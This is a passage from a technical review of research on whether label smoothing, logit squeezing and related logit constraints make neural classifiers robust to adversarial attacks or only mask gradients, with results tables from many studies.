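| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | FGSM | 20-step PGD on cross-entropy | 20-step PGD on logit gap |
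|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, noise 20 | 92.9% | 75.3% | 43.0% | 41.3% |
| Smoothing, noise 30 | 90.7% | 64.8% | 53.9% | 40.7% |
| Squeezing, noise 20 | 92.7% | 76.4% | 52.6% | 48.8% |
| Squeezing, noise 30 | 90.5% | 72.1% | 52.3% | 49.7% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 56.2% | 45.8% | 46.9% |

The squeezed networks kept about 50% accuracy under attack, compared with roughly 47% for adversarial training, and they were also more accurate on clean images. They took 160,000 training steps, whereas adversarial training used as much computation as 640,000 ordinary steps. The label-smoothed network with 53.9% accuracy under the attack on cross-entropy had only 40.7% under the attack on the logit gap, so it beat adversarial training under the first attack but not the second.

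Longer attacks also reduced the advantage of squeezing. For the network with a noise level of 30, accuracy under the attack on the logit gap fell from 49.7% at 20 steps to 45.3% at 40 and 40.9% at 1,000. Shafahi and colleagues accept that adversarial training is more robust against attacks this strong. Restarting the 20-step attack on cross-entropy from nine random points lowered accuracy only from 52.3% to 49.9%.

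They considered gradient masking but argued against it, because PGD reduced accuracy to zero when the size of the change was effectively unlimited, and the loss varied smoothly around the eight images they plotted. These checks would expose an attack that had failed completely, but they are less informative about one that makes progress and still misses many adversarial examples within the bound.

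On CIFAR-100, squeezing with noise kept 26.0% accuracy under 200-step PGD, compared with 16.5% for adversarial training. The adversarial training used only two PGD steps per batch, so it was a weak baseline.

### Label smoothing without noise

Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, reported a stronger result for smoothing alone. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 pictures altered only by the usual random crops and flips, without Gaussian noise. Under ten-step PGD, the network's accuracy was 41.7% with smoothing and zero without it. Smoothing reduced accuracy on clean pictures only slightly, from 87.4% to 86.9%.

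At a smoothing strength of 0.75, the range of the logits shrank from about 20 to 1.2, and the logits formed two tight groups, one for correct classes and one for wrong classes. Summers and Dinneen spread the smoothed share over only the nine wrong classes, so the target was 0.25 for the correct class and 0.083 for each wrong class. The loss is lowest when the gap between the correct and wrong logits is log 3, or about 1.1, and the network came close to this. Summers and Dinneen suggested that such consistent logits might contribute to the robustness.

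Label smoothing with a strength of only 0.01 raised accuracy under FGSM, a one-step attack, from 6.1% to 38.3%. Robustness to PGD increased more gradually as the smoothing got stronger, and it varied greatly between datasets and with the number of attack steps.

| Data and training | FGSM | 5-step PGD | 10-step PGD | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, smoothing | 54.7% | 49.4% | 41.7% | 34.4% |
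| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 50.5% | 51.0% | 46.1% | 45.3% |
| SVHN, smoothing | 50.8% | 15.1% | 4.4% | 1.3% |
| SVHN, adversarial training | 50.5% | 47.3% | 39.6% | 38.0% |
| CIFAR-100, smoothing | 11.5% | 2.3% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 26.2% | 27.2% | 23.9% | 23.6% |

Doubling the number of PGD steps from ten to twenty achieves little against adversarially trained networks, but every increase in steps finds many more adversarial examples for the smoothed CIFAR-10 network. With 1,000 steps, the smoothed network's accuracy dropped to 7.2%, while the adversarially trained network's stayed at 45.2%. SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients by querying the network at nearby points instead of computing them directly, lowered the smoothed network's accuracy to 8.9%. Summers and Dinneen concluded that smoothing gives only mild protection in the worst case but makes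 adversarial examples much harder to find.

This partly reconciles their result with the zero that Shafahi and colleagues measured on MNIST, using 40 steps of PGD and a much larger bound. Smoothing did protect against a ten-step attack on CIFAR-10, but most of that protection disappeared when the attack ran for more steps.

### Attacks made on another network

The attacks described so far are all white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the network's weights and can compute its gradients. In the black-box attacks in these studies, the attacker creates adversarial examples on a separate network and then tries them on the target. The attacker never uses the target's gradients, so misleading gradients cannot hinder the attack. Black-box results are therefore among the better evidence for the view that small logits make a classifier robust.

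Summers and Dinneen used ten-step PGD to create adversarial examples on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. A second ordinary network classified 26.8% of them correctly, and a smoothed network classified 66.7% correctly. When the examples came from another smoothed network, the smoothed target still got 67.3% right, and 60.8% when PGD ran for 1,000 steps. The smoothed network's lowest accuracy across all the source networks they tried was more than ten points above that of any other defence. The advantage almost disappeared on CIFAR-100, where the smoothed network got 37.0% right and the ordinary one 33.3%.

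Shafahi and colleagues reported up to 73% accuracy for smoothing with noise under black-box PGD, against 64% for adversarial training. They attacked the smoothed networks with examples created on an adversarially trained network, and the adversarially trained network with examples created on a second copy of it. This setup favours smoothing, because adversarial examples usually transfer better between networks with similar training.

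The CIFAR-10 results show that smoothing changes more than the scale of the logits, since rescaling an ordinary network's logits would not change any of its predictions on these pictures. But the smoothed network still has many adversarial examples, since the 1,000-step white-box attack found one within the bound for most pictures. Many of them therefore differ from those of ordinary networks.

### How much of logit pairing's gain comes from smaller logits

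Although Kannan and colleagues explained adversarial logit pairing by the similarity between a picture and its altered version, the penalty also limits the logits. Summers and Dinneen showed this by expanding it. If z holds the logits of the original picture and z′ those of the altered one, then

‖z − z′‖² = ‖z‖² + ‖z′‖² − 2 z·z′

The first two terms apply logit squeezing to both pictures, and only the last term rewards similarity between their logits. The penalty also grows with the square of the logits' overall scale, so shrinking all the logits lowers it whenever the two pictures have different logits.

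Summers and Dinneen found that adding logit pairing to adversarial training roughly halved the variance of the logits in their CIFAR-10 networks, from 8.31 to 4.02. To test whether this mattered for robustness, they added logit squeezing to adversarial training without pairing. Under ten-step PGD, squeezing gave slightly more than half the improvement that pairing had. Adding squeezing to training that already used pairing lowered robustness at every strength they tried, as one would expect if pairing had already shrunk the logits enough.

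This experiment separates the effects of small logits and similarity better than the ImageNet comparison did. But pairing improved results by only 3 to 4 percentage points in total, so squeezing accounts for about two of those points.

Summers and Dinneen then combined adversarial training with label smoothing, logit squeezing, a separate similarity term and blended training images. The combination kept 51.1% accuracy under 1,000-step PGD, almost six points more than adversarial training alone. Under SPSA, the advantage was only 2.5 points (47.9% against 45.4%), which they took as a sign of both some gradient masking and a real gain. Accuracy on clean images fell from 75.8% to 68.5%.

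### How smoothing could move the boundaries

A real gain in robustness requires the decision boundaries to move, and Goibert and Dohmatob suggest how label smoothing could move them. Smoothing penalises points that the network classifies too confidently, and it also increases the penalty for points that the network gets badly wrong. They argue that this pushes the boundary towards regions with few data points, roughly midway between the classes, which leaves more room between the boundary and the points on either side.

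A linear classifier for two classes illustrates the idea. Feature j has mean μⱼ in one class and −μⱼ in the other, with variance σⱼ². For positive means, the most accurate linear classifier gives the feature a weight proportional to μⱼ/σⱼ². The most robust one uses (μⱼ − ε)/σⱼ² and ignores every feature whose mean is below ε, because an attacker can cancel such a feature. In the paper's example, the most accurate classifier weights all features equally. Training with a variant of label smoothing gave larger weights to the more important features, as robustness requires. The resulting classifiers withstood attacks better, particularly at low smoothing strengths, and lost little ordinary accuracy.

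The variant, adversarial label smoothing, gives the whole smoothed share to the class with the lowest logit. This choice raises the loss most, so Goibert and Dohmatob regard it as adversarial training applied to the labels instead of the images. With two classes, it smooths only the labels of points the classifier gets right, so the example is less informative about ordinary smoothing.

For deep networks, they rely on the gradient argument of Shafahi and colleagues, but their version of the formula has 1 in place of the logit gap. It therefore leaves out the harm from a smaller gap and includes only the benefit of smaller gradients. That omission matters because on MNIST, when there was no noise, the smaller gap cancelled the whole benefit.

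Goibert and Dohmatob tested four kinds of label smoothing on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They used four attacks: FGSM, its iterative version BIM, DeepFool, which searches for the nearest decision boundary, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that makes another class's logit the largest. Smoothed networks were generally more accurate under attack than ordinary ones. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10 under FGSM with a bound of 0.05, or about 13 colour levels, accuracy with standard label smoothing was 25.4% at a strength of 0.005 and 38.9% at 0.4. According to a footnote, the Carlini–Wagner attack ran for too few iterations on this network and the SVHN network, and more iterations "would have broken the models".

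### Penalties on entropy and variance

An earlier method pushed the logits in the opposite direction and also seemed to help. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017) derived an estimate similar to the one above for a version of FGSM that limits the overall length of the change. They then replaced each picture's sensitivity with the dataset average, which left the gap between the two largest logits as the main predictor of which pictures an attacker can flip. Over 95% of the successful FGSM attacks they examined, with bounds below 50 colour levels, moved the second-ranked class into first place.

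They therefore tried to widen the gaps by adding the entropy of the predictions to the loss. This encourages confidence, whereas label smoothing and the confidence penalty discourage it. On MNIST, accuracy rose under PGD and under a one-step attack aimed at the least likely class. A wide network on CIFAR-10 also improved under the one-step attack, and its clean accuracy stayed at 94%. The entropy penalty did not significantly improve robustness to black-box attacks.

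In the formula, either larger or smaller gaps can raise robustness, provided that the gradients do not change in proportion. The results of Cubuk and colleagues therefore fit the formula but are hard to reconcile with the claim that large logits are themselves harmful. Later work on bounded logits and rescaling addresses this problem.

A more recent method again limits the logits. In *Neural Uncertainty Principle*, Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026) argue that a network cannot have both arbitrarily sharp decision boundaries and low sensitivity everywhere. Their first defence puts random values in place of the training-image pixels where the product of pixel value and loss gradient is largest. A ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 kept 77.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD with a bound of 8/255.

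They also used two attacks from AutoAttack, a standard set of robustness tests. Both are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One maximises the cross-entropy, and it left accuracy at 77.0%. The other maximises a ratio of logit differences, which stays the same when all the logits are scaled by the same positive factor, and it cut accuracy to 1.3%.

To fix this weakness, Zhang and colleagues added a penalty on the variance of the ten logits. Like label smoothing, this limits the differences between logits but not their average. Accuracy under the attack on the logit ratio rose from 1.3% to 43.3%, but it fell from 77.0% to 36.9% under the cross-entropy version and from 77.6% to 62.7% under 20-step PGD. Since an attacker can choose the method, the lowest figure, 36.9%, is the most useful. The table compares it with the result for TRADES, a form of adversarial training.

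| Network | Masking only | With variance penalty | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.3% | 36.9% | 42.3% |
| ViT-Tiny | 14.0% | 14.6% | 32.5% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.2% | 21.9% | 28.1% |

The penalty made a large difference in two of the three networks, and training took between a quarter and a half as long as with TRADES. The ResNet-18 was also much more accurate on clean pictures, at 87.6% against 74.6%. Zhang and colleagues also introduced a term that pulls the prediction for a masked picture towards the prediction for a uniform blank one, and part of the gain may come from that term. They did not test the variance penalty without it or run the rest of AutoAttack, which includes an attack that uses no gradients.

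## The case that small logits only mislead the attack

Rescaling a network's logits leaves all its adversarial examples in place, but it can stop an attack from finding them. Sceptics argue that this effect, called gradient masking, explains much of the robustness credited to small logits.

Logit size can mask gradients in two ways. If the logits are very large, softmax saturates and the gradient vanishes. If training has squeezed or smoothed the logits, the gradient usually remains, but the loss around an image can have many small peaks. An attack that climbs the nearest peak stops there, even if a misclassified image lies elsewhere within the perturbation bound.

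### Large logits and vanishing gradients

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the gradient that PGD normally follows as

∇ₓ loss = −(1 − p_y)∇ₓz_y + Σ pᵢ∇ₓzᵢ

where y is the correct class and the sum runs over the wrong ones. As the network becomes more certain, p_y approaches 1, every other pᵢ approaches 0, and all the terms shrink. At first this does no harm, because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, and a tiny number has a sign too. The trouble starts when the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero. If the logits for the cat photograph were 50 times as large, the gap between cat and dog would be 100 and the probability of dog about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Standard 32-bit arithmetic stores numbers at full precision only down to about 10⁻³⁸. Once all the wrong-class probabilities become zero, PGD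 has no direction to move in.

Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2016, produces logits this large as a side effect. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the procedure. A teacher network trains with its logits divided by a high temperature T, then labels the training images with its softened probabilities. A second network of the same size trains on these labels at the same temperature. It is then used at temperature 1, which increases its confidence, according to *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016). To fit its labels despite the division by T, the second network learns logits about T times as large as usual, and they stay that large at temperature 1.

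Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, measured the effect on MNIST. Distillation at T = 100 raised the average sum of the absolute logits from 5.8 to 482. An existing attack, which changes a few pixels to make the network predict a chosen digit, succeeded only 0.45% of the time against the distilled network. This attack followed the gradients of the logits and treated all changes in them as equally important. But distillation magnified irrelevant changes, such as moving a wrong class's logit from −100 to −90, which leaves its probability at practically zero. The gradient of the softmax output vanished when Carlini and Wagner used it instead. They then divided the logits by T inside the attack and simplified how it selected pixels. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of the digits against the distilled network, changing 4.7% of the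 pixels on average, and on 86% against an undefended network.

Label smoothing, the proposed replacement for this defence, pushes the logits in the opposite direction. Weak attacks fail against both methods, so their failure is poor evidence that small logits protect a network.

Gradients can vanish even in a network with no defence against attack. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to decide whether a bubble on a scanned US ballot was marked or blank. The task is so easy that some networks become almost completely certain. For one image, a 20-layer network produced logits of 49.2 and −48.6. The wrong class's probability, about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, became zero in the computer, and so did the whole gradient. A similar-looking image with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 still had a usable gradient.

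This distorted the robustness results badly. A version of PGD that used cross-entropy left the network with 16.8% accuracy when each pixel could change by 4 levels out of 255, but 64.7% when each could change by 16. Accuracy was still 64.4% when every pixel could take any value, which would let an attacker turn a blank bubble into a marked one. Mahmood and colleagues then replaced the cross-entropy with the difference between the two logits, and accuracy fell to zero at every bound they tried. For a linear classifier whose gradients had not vanished on such images, the two losses gave the same results.

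### An attack loss that ignores scale

The logit difference does not saturate, but it still grows and shrinks with the logits. Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. They therefore divide it by another difference:

loss = −(z_y − largest wrong logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

For the cat photograph, with logits of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for the rest, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 0), or −0.4. Doubling the logits gives −(10 − 6)/(10 − 0), again −0.4. Adding 10 to every logit also leaves the loss unchanged, because the formula contains only differences. The loss becomes positive only when the network misclassifies the picture. Croce and Hein call it the difference-of-logits-ratio loss, and AutoAttack uses a version of it that targets one wrong class at a time.

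Croce and Hein showed how much scale matters using a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradients were zero for almost every pixel value. PGD on cross-entropy was ineffective against the original network but found far more adversarial examples once they divided the logits by a constant. In a comparison on 43 defended networks, attacks using the plain logit difference did up to 21 points worse than attacks using the ratio, and never more than 5 points better.

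Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, scaled the logits of one network up and down. The network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and they tested it with four attacks that alter words or letters to change the label. All versions in the table make identical predictions and classify 89.0% of the unaltered reviews correctly.

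| Version of the classifier | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.1% |
| Logits enlarged | 37.7% | 54.4% | 59.3% | 65.6% |
| Logits shrunk | 31.2% | 21.0% | 25.2% | 32.2% |
| Logits enlarged, attacker rescales them | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.9% | 21.1% |
| Logits shrunk, attacker rescales them | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.9% | 22.0% |

The attacks use changes in the network's confidence to find promising alterations. Confidence is always close to 100% with enlarged logits and averaged 50.00007% with shrunken ones, so in both cases the attacker gets very little information. Enlarging the logits tripled accuracy under several attacks, while shrinking them had a smaller effect, and none under BAE. To undo the effect, Raina and colleagues searched for the temperature at which an attack worked best, created the altered texts at that temperature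 and tested them on the unmodified classifier.

Rescaling deals with only one cause of masking. Smoothed and squeezed networks have moderate logits, and their gradients do not vanish through rounding. If PGD fails on them, the direction of the gradient must be misleading or the search must get stuck.

### Logit pairing and squeezing under longer attacks

The first serious test was of adversarial logit pairing, for which Kannan and colleagues had reported 27.9% accuracy under targeted attacks on ImageNet. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) used the released network and evaluation code in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. Raising the number of PGD steps from the default of 20 to 100 lowered accuracy considerably. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network predicted the attacker's chosen class for 98.6% of the images. Under untargeted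 attacks, accuracy was 0.1%.

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found that logit pairing sometimes made it bumpier and lowered it near the original image. Attacks needed more steps on the network trained with logit pairing than on an ordinary one, but succeeded about as often. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result in private correspondence, but replied that their figures came from different, unreleased networks. The test therefore shows that the released network was not robust, but it does not show how the unreleased ones would have performed.

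Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested logit squeezing itself in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They trained their own networks with Gaussian noise, as Kannan and colleagues had. They tuned PGD's step size and number of steps, then repeated the attack from 10,000 random starting points for MNIST and 100 for CIFAR-10. They counted a picture as robust only if every run failed.

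| Data and training | SPSA, which uses no gradients | Default PGD | Tuned PGD, one start | Tuned PGD, many starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, squeezing | 54.1% | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 92.9% | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, squeezing | 13.6% | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 11.8% | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

On CIFAR-10, squeezing did much better than adversarial training under the default attack but clearly worse under the strongest one. Adversarial training also did poorly because the bound was 16 colour levels, twice the usual size. These figures therefore can't be compared directly with the 40.9% that Shafahi and colleagues' squeezed network kept under 1,000 steps at a bound of 8. But Shafahi and colleagues used only nine random restarts for their 20-step attack on cross-entropy, and the attack needed far more starts than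 that on some of Mosbach and colleagues' images.

For one network trained with clean logit pairing, which pairs unaltered pictures at random, Mosbach and colleagues recorded the final loss of all 10,000 attacks on individual digits. For some digits, only a small share of the starting points led to a misclassification. Mądry and colleagues had conjectured that PGD can stand in for all gradient-based attacks because they found no such outliers, so their evidence does not apply to networks trained with clean pairing or squeezing. Plots of the loss around squeezed networks' inputs showed many local peaks, whereas Shafahi and colleagues had seen smooth surfaces around the eight images they plotted.

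Adversarial logit pairing did better, with between 85.7% and 89.9% accuracy on MNIST under the strongest attack, about the same as adversarial training. As with the ImageNet figure, this is little evidence that small logits improve robustness, because the training also used adversarial examples.

### Label smoothing under eight attacks

Fu and colleagues carried out the most detailed test of label smoothing alone. They trained a wide 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.9, the smoothing strength that worked best against PGD, and compared it with networks trained by standard adversarial training and by TRADES. The perturbation bound was 8 colour levels throughout.

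| Attack | Smoothing | Adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74% | 86.83% | 84.92% |
| FGSM | 67.17% | 56.88% | 64.87% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.01% | 52.32% | 56.12% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.83% | 51.24% | 55.09% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 73.15% | 51.14% | 55.89% |
| PGD on the logit gap, 20 steps | 74.10% | 50.73% | 53.69% |
| Multi-target attack | 25.02% | 50.34% | 52.55% |
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | 6.86% | 49.35% | 53.15% |
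| Diversified starting points | 0.15% | 49.13% | 52.71% |

With 20-step PGD, the smoothed network seems far more robust than the other two. The first reason for doubt is that its accuracy was higher against 20 steps than against 10. Fu and colleagues halved the step size whenever they doubled the number of steps, so the shorter attack took larger steps. They suggest that large steps help the search escape a bad local direction. The other two networks' accuracy hardly depended on the step size.

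Switching the attack's loss from cross-entropy to the logit gap changed the smoothed network's accuracy by less than a point, so saturated probabilities cannot have been protecting it. The attacks that worked varied the search in other ways. The multi-target attack runs 18 times, each time raising a different wrong class's logit relative to the correct one. Auto-PGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack, starts with steps of twice the bound and halves them when progress stalls. The most successful attack runs 20 times, each time from a starting point chosen to make the logits differ from those of the other runs. Some of the drop in accuracy under the multi-target attack and the most successful attack may come from running them more often, but Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 6.86% without a comparable number of repeats.

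The starting point also mattered in the original Carlini–Wagner attack, which penalises the overall length of the change and does not move in fixed steps. The smoothed network kept 37.8% accuracy when the search began at the original image, but 8.5% when it began at a black image. The adversarially trained network kept 43.1% and 42.1%, respectively.

Fu and colleagues then created adversarial examples on an ordinary network and tried them on the three others.

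| Attack on the ordinary network | Smoothing | Adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 50.31% | 84.75% | 86.11% |
| PGD | 8.15% | 85.15% | 88.63% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 9.23% | 85.19% | 87.90% |

This black-box test is the most telling evidence against label smoothing, because the smoothed network's own gradients played no part in it. PGD examples made for an ordinary network fooled the smoothed one more than nine times out of ten, although PGD on the smoothed network itself had failed on three-quarters of the pictures. The adversarially trained network classified nearly as many of the transferred pictures correctly as unaltered ones. (TRADES has a higher accuracy here than on unaltered pictures, so the two tables may count different sets of pictures.)

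The result conflicts with that of Summers and Dinneen, whose smoothed network classified 66.7% of transferred examples correctly. Their examples were weaker, since a second ordinary network got 26.8% of them right. They also used a smaller network and a ten-step attack. Fu and colleagues did not test their examples on a second ordinary network, so smoothing may have given some protection compared with one. Any protection was small, because the smoothed network classified only 8.15% of the pictures correctly.

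Fu and colleagues conclude that label smoothing "does not bring real robustness or stable robustness". They still consider it useful when someone needs a weak defence quickly, because it adds almost no computation and preserves ordinary accuracy. They say they did not discover why smoothing changes the network in this way.

### Imbalanced gradients

*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) offers a partial explanation. An attacker can flip a prediction by lowering the correct logit or raising a rival's. The gradient of the logit gap combines a term for each. When the two terms call for opposite changes to a pixel, the larger one determines the direction, which may be the wrong one.

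Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional input, x = 0, which the attacker may move by up to 2 in either direction. Near the start, the correct logit falls faster towards x = 2 than the rival's logit rises towards x = −2. But the prediction is still correct at x = 2, whereas the rival's logit overtakes the correct one at x = −2. An attack on the gap between the two logits therefore moves to x = 2 and fails, while an attack on the rival's logit alone succeeds.

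Label smoothing should make such cases more common, because it trains all wrong classes towards the same logit. Ma and colleagues argue that this shrinks the gradients of the wrong-class logits with respect to the picture, so the correct class's gradient dominates. The weights in the cross-entropy gradient increase the imbalance. For the cat photograph, dog has about 70% as much weight as cat. But in a network that exactly fits smoothed targets with α = 0.9, the correct class has a weight of 0.81 and each rival 0.09, so an attack on cross-entropy is mostly directed at lowering the correct logit.

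To get round the problem, Ma and colleagues split the attack into two stages. For the first 20 of 100 steps, it follows only one of the two terms, alternating between them with each restart. For the remaining 80, it follows the full logit gap. They then trained wide CIFAR-10 networks with and without label smoothing at a strength of 0.5.

| Training | FGSM | PGD | Two-stage attack |
|---|---|---|---|
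| Standard | 26.41% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Standard, with smoothing | 48.09% | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 56.88% | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial, with smoothing | 59.10% | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Smoothing appeared to add 11 points to standard training and 6 to adversarial training under PGD, but it added nothing to either under the two-stage attack. Ma and colleagues also measured the imbalance directly and found that it rose as soon as they added smoothing, most with standard training.

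Fu and colleagues consider this explanation too absolute, and their results suggest that it is incomplete. Changing the attack's starting point reduced their smoothed network's accuracy more than changing which wrong class the attack aimed at. But a starting point far from the picture can also move the search to a place where the gradients are better balanced, so the two accounts may describe the same obstacle. Attacks in the two studies reduced the accuracy of smoothed CIFAR-10 networks to 0% and 0.15% at the usual bound, so smoothing did not move the decision boundaries far enough to protect more than a handful of pictures.

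### Attacks without gradients

Defenders of small logits can reply that some of these networks also resist attacks that use no gradients, and gradient masking should not affect those attacks. Summers and Dinneen's smoothed network kept 8.9% accuracy under SPSA. Kanai and colleagues later found that networks trained to limit their logits kept between 20% and 38% accuracy under Square Attack, which adds random square patches of colour to a picture and keeps those that bring the network closer to a mistake.

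However, a bumpy loss can also trap attacks that don't use gradients, because SPSA and Square Attack are both guided by how the network's scores change after a small change to the input. Mosbach and colleagues' MNIST network, trained with logit squeezing, kept 54.1% accuracy under SPSA, more than under tuned PGD with a single start, even though adversarial examples existed for at least 95% of the digits.

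*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) misleads such attacks by multiplying all the logits by a new random positive number each time someone queries the network. This changes the scores but leaves every adversarial example in place. With multipliers between 0.5 and 1,000, Square Attack's success rate on an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network fell from 100% to 43%. An attacker who averaged ten queries at every step still succeeded on only about 43% of pictures. A network can therefore withstand Square Attack on more than half of all pictures without being any more robust.

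Label smoothing works differently, because a smoothed network gives the same scores every time. Even a fixed rescaling would not hinder an attack that only checks whether the logit gap has shrunk, because every comparison would have the same result. The analogy therefore shows that partial accuracy under a score-based attack can be illusory, but not that it is for smoothed networks. A better test would be an attack that uses only the predicted class, against which Dashtbani and colleagues say their defence is ineffective. Fu and colleagues' transferred examples were also created without scores from the smoothed network, and they removed most of its robustness.

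### Word substitution in text

Results on text classifiers provide another reply. In *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing*, Yang, Roth and colleagues (2022) trained BERT, a language model, to classify texts, both without label smoothing and with it at a strength of 0.45. The attacks replaced words with similar ones. TextFooler and BAE query the model repeatedly, and SemAttack uses its gradients. One attack changed the film review "at once half-baked and overheated" to "at once warm and overheated", which fooled the ordinary model, but it found no change that fooled the smoothed one. The table gives the share of correctly classified texts that each attack flipped, without and with smoothing.

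| Data | TextFooler | BAE | SemAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 88.3% → 77.5% | 74.8% → 62.8% | 52.7% → 30.5% |
| Yelp (restaurant reviews) | 99.3% → 92.9% | 55.4% → 45.1% | 93.6% → 36.2% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 96.4% → 88.9% | 57.1% → 53.4% | 86.4% → 54.1% |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 96.5% → 96.2% | 75.0% → 74.8% | 99.1% → 91.9% |

Smoothing lowered every attack's success rate and barely affected ordinary accuracy. On AG News and SST-2, the altered texts that fooled the smoothed model were generally less natural than those that fooled the ordinary model. But the gains were by far the largest against SemAttack, the only attack that uses gradients. On SNLI, the two query-based attacks succeeded almost as often as they did without smoothing. When Yang and colleagues tested the models on a different dataset from the one used for training, the gains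 were mostly smaller.

We would expect this pattern if much of the benefit came from masking. The results from query-based attacks are also inconclusive, because Raina and colleagues showed that rescaling can mislead TextFooler. But their shrunken logits gained only three points against TextFooler and none against BAE, whereas smoothing on AG News gained about eleven and twelve. The datasets and models differ, but low confidence alone does not seem to explain gains that large. Yang and colleagues did not repeat their attacks with the temperature corrected, which would have shown how much of the gain remained.

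Raina and colleagues did make that correction when they tested their own defence, which trains the classifier with its logits divided by 200. As in defensive distillation, the network compensates by pushing its logits further apart. Even after they corrected the temperature, accuracy rose from 18.8% to 26.8% under TextFooler and from 21.1% to 35.2% under DeepWordBug, while accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by one point. On film reviews, at least, a method that enlarges the logits made the classifier more robust, and the gain remained after rescaling.

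## The case that only the ratio of logit gap to input sensitivity matters

Most of the defences discussed so far limit the size of the logits, but Raina and colleagues made a text classifier more robust with a method that enlarges them. Both results are possible if logit size does not by itself affect robustness.

### Dividing every logit by ten

Dividing all the weights and biases of a trained network's last layer by ten also divides every logit by ten. Every prediction and every adversarial example stays the same.

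Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) give a general version of this argument in *Pay attention to your loss*. An ordinary feed-forward network has a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how much its logits can change per unit of change in the input. Dividing the logits by L produces a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and the same decision boundaries, accuracy and robustness.

The estimate of the smallest successful change is the logit gap divided by the gradient gap. Dividing the logits by a constant shrinks both gaps by the same factor, so the estimate stays the same. Pixel values in these made-up examples run from 0 to 1.

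| Logit gap | Gradient gap | Smallest successful change | In colour levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 0.02 | 5 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.02 | 5 |
| 1 | 500 | 0.002 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.2 | 51 |

The first two rows could describe one network before and after the division. The third network has small logits but is ten times easier to attack than either, and the fourth has large logits but is ten times harder to attack.

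Supporters of small logits can accept this, because their claim is about training. Training a network with a constraint that keeps its logits small may produce different weights, and therefore different decision boundaries, than training it without one. Dividing the logits after training cannot test this claim because the weights are already fixed.

### Small logits without robustness

Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness*. They began with a theoretical reason to expect finite logits to improve robustness. The one-hot loss is lowest at infinite logits, but two images with different labels are a finite distance apart. The logits would have to change infinitely over that distance, so no finite Lipschitz constant could exist. Label smoothing and logit squeezing remove this obstacle by making the optimal logits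 finite. However, they point out that infinite logits do not immediately imply vulnerability, because the logit gaps are infinite too.

Béthune and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant of an unconstrained two-class network grows without limit as its training loss approaches zero. In their MNIST network, the largest weight norm of any layer grew fivefold over 25 passes through the training data, while accuracy stayed around 99%. By the rescaling argument, a growing Lipschitz constant is harmless if the logit gaps grow in proportion.

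Kanai and colleagues then trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with many strengths of smoothing and squeezing. They attacked the networks with 100 steps of PGD at a bound of 4 colour levels, half the usual size. Robust accuracy was almost zero whenever the average norm of the logits exceeded about seven. Taken alone, this looks like good evidence that small logits make networks more robust.

In other networks, they limited the logits directly by applying the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) just before softmax. Tanh rises from −1 to 1, so multiplying its output by a constant γ keeps every logit between −γ and γ. The largest γ they tried was 1.2, so with ten classes the norm of the logits could not exceed 3.8. This is well below seven, yet the networks were vulnerable whenever the values before tanh (the pre-logits) were large.

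Because tanh always increases, the class with the largest pre-logit also has the largest logit, so removing tanh from a trained network would not change how it classifies any picture. Kanai and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest when the pre-logits are infinite, because tanh reaches its limits only there. Training can therefore enlarge the pre-logits just as it enlarges the logits of an ordinary network.

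### A function with a peak

To limit the pre-logits as well, Kanai and colleagues designed the bounded logit function, which can be written as

g(z) = tanh(z/2) + 2zσ(z)(1 − σ(z)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

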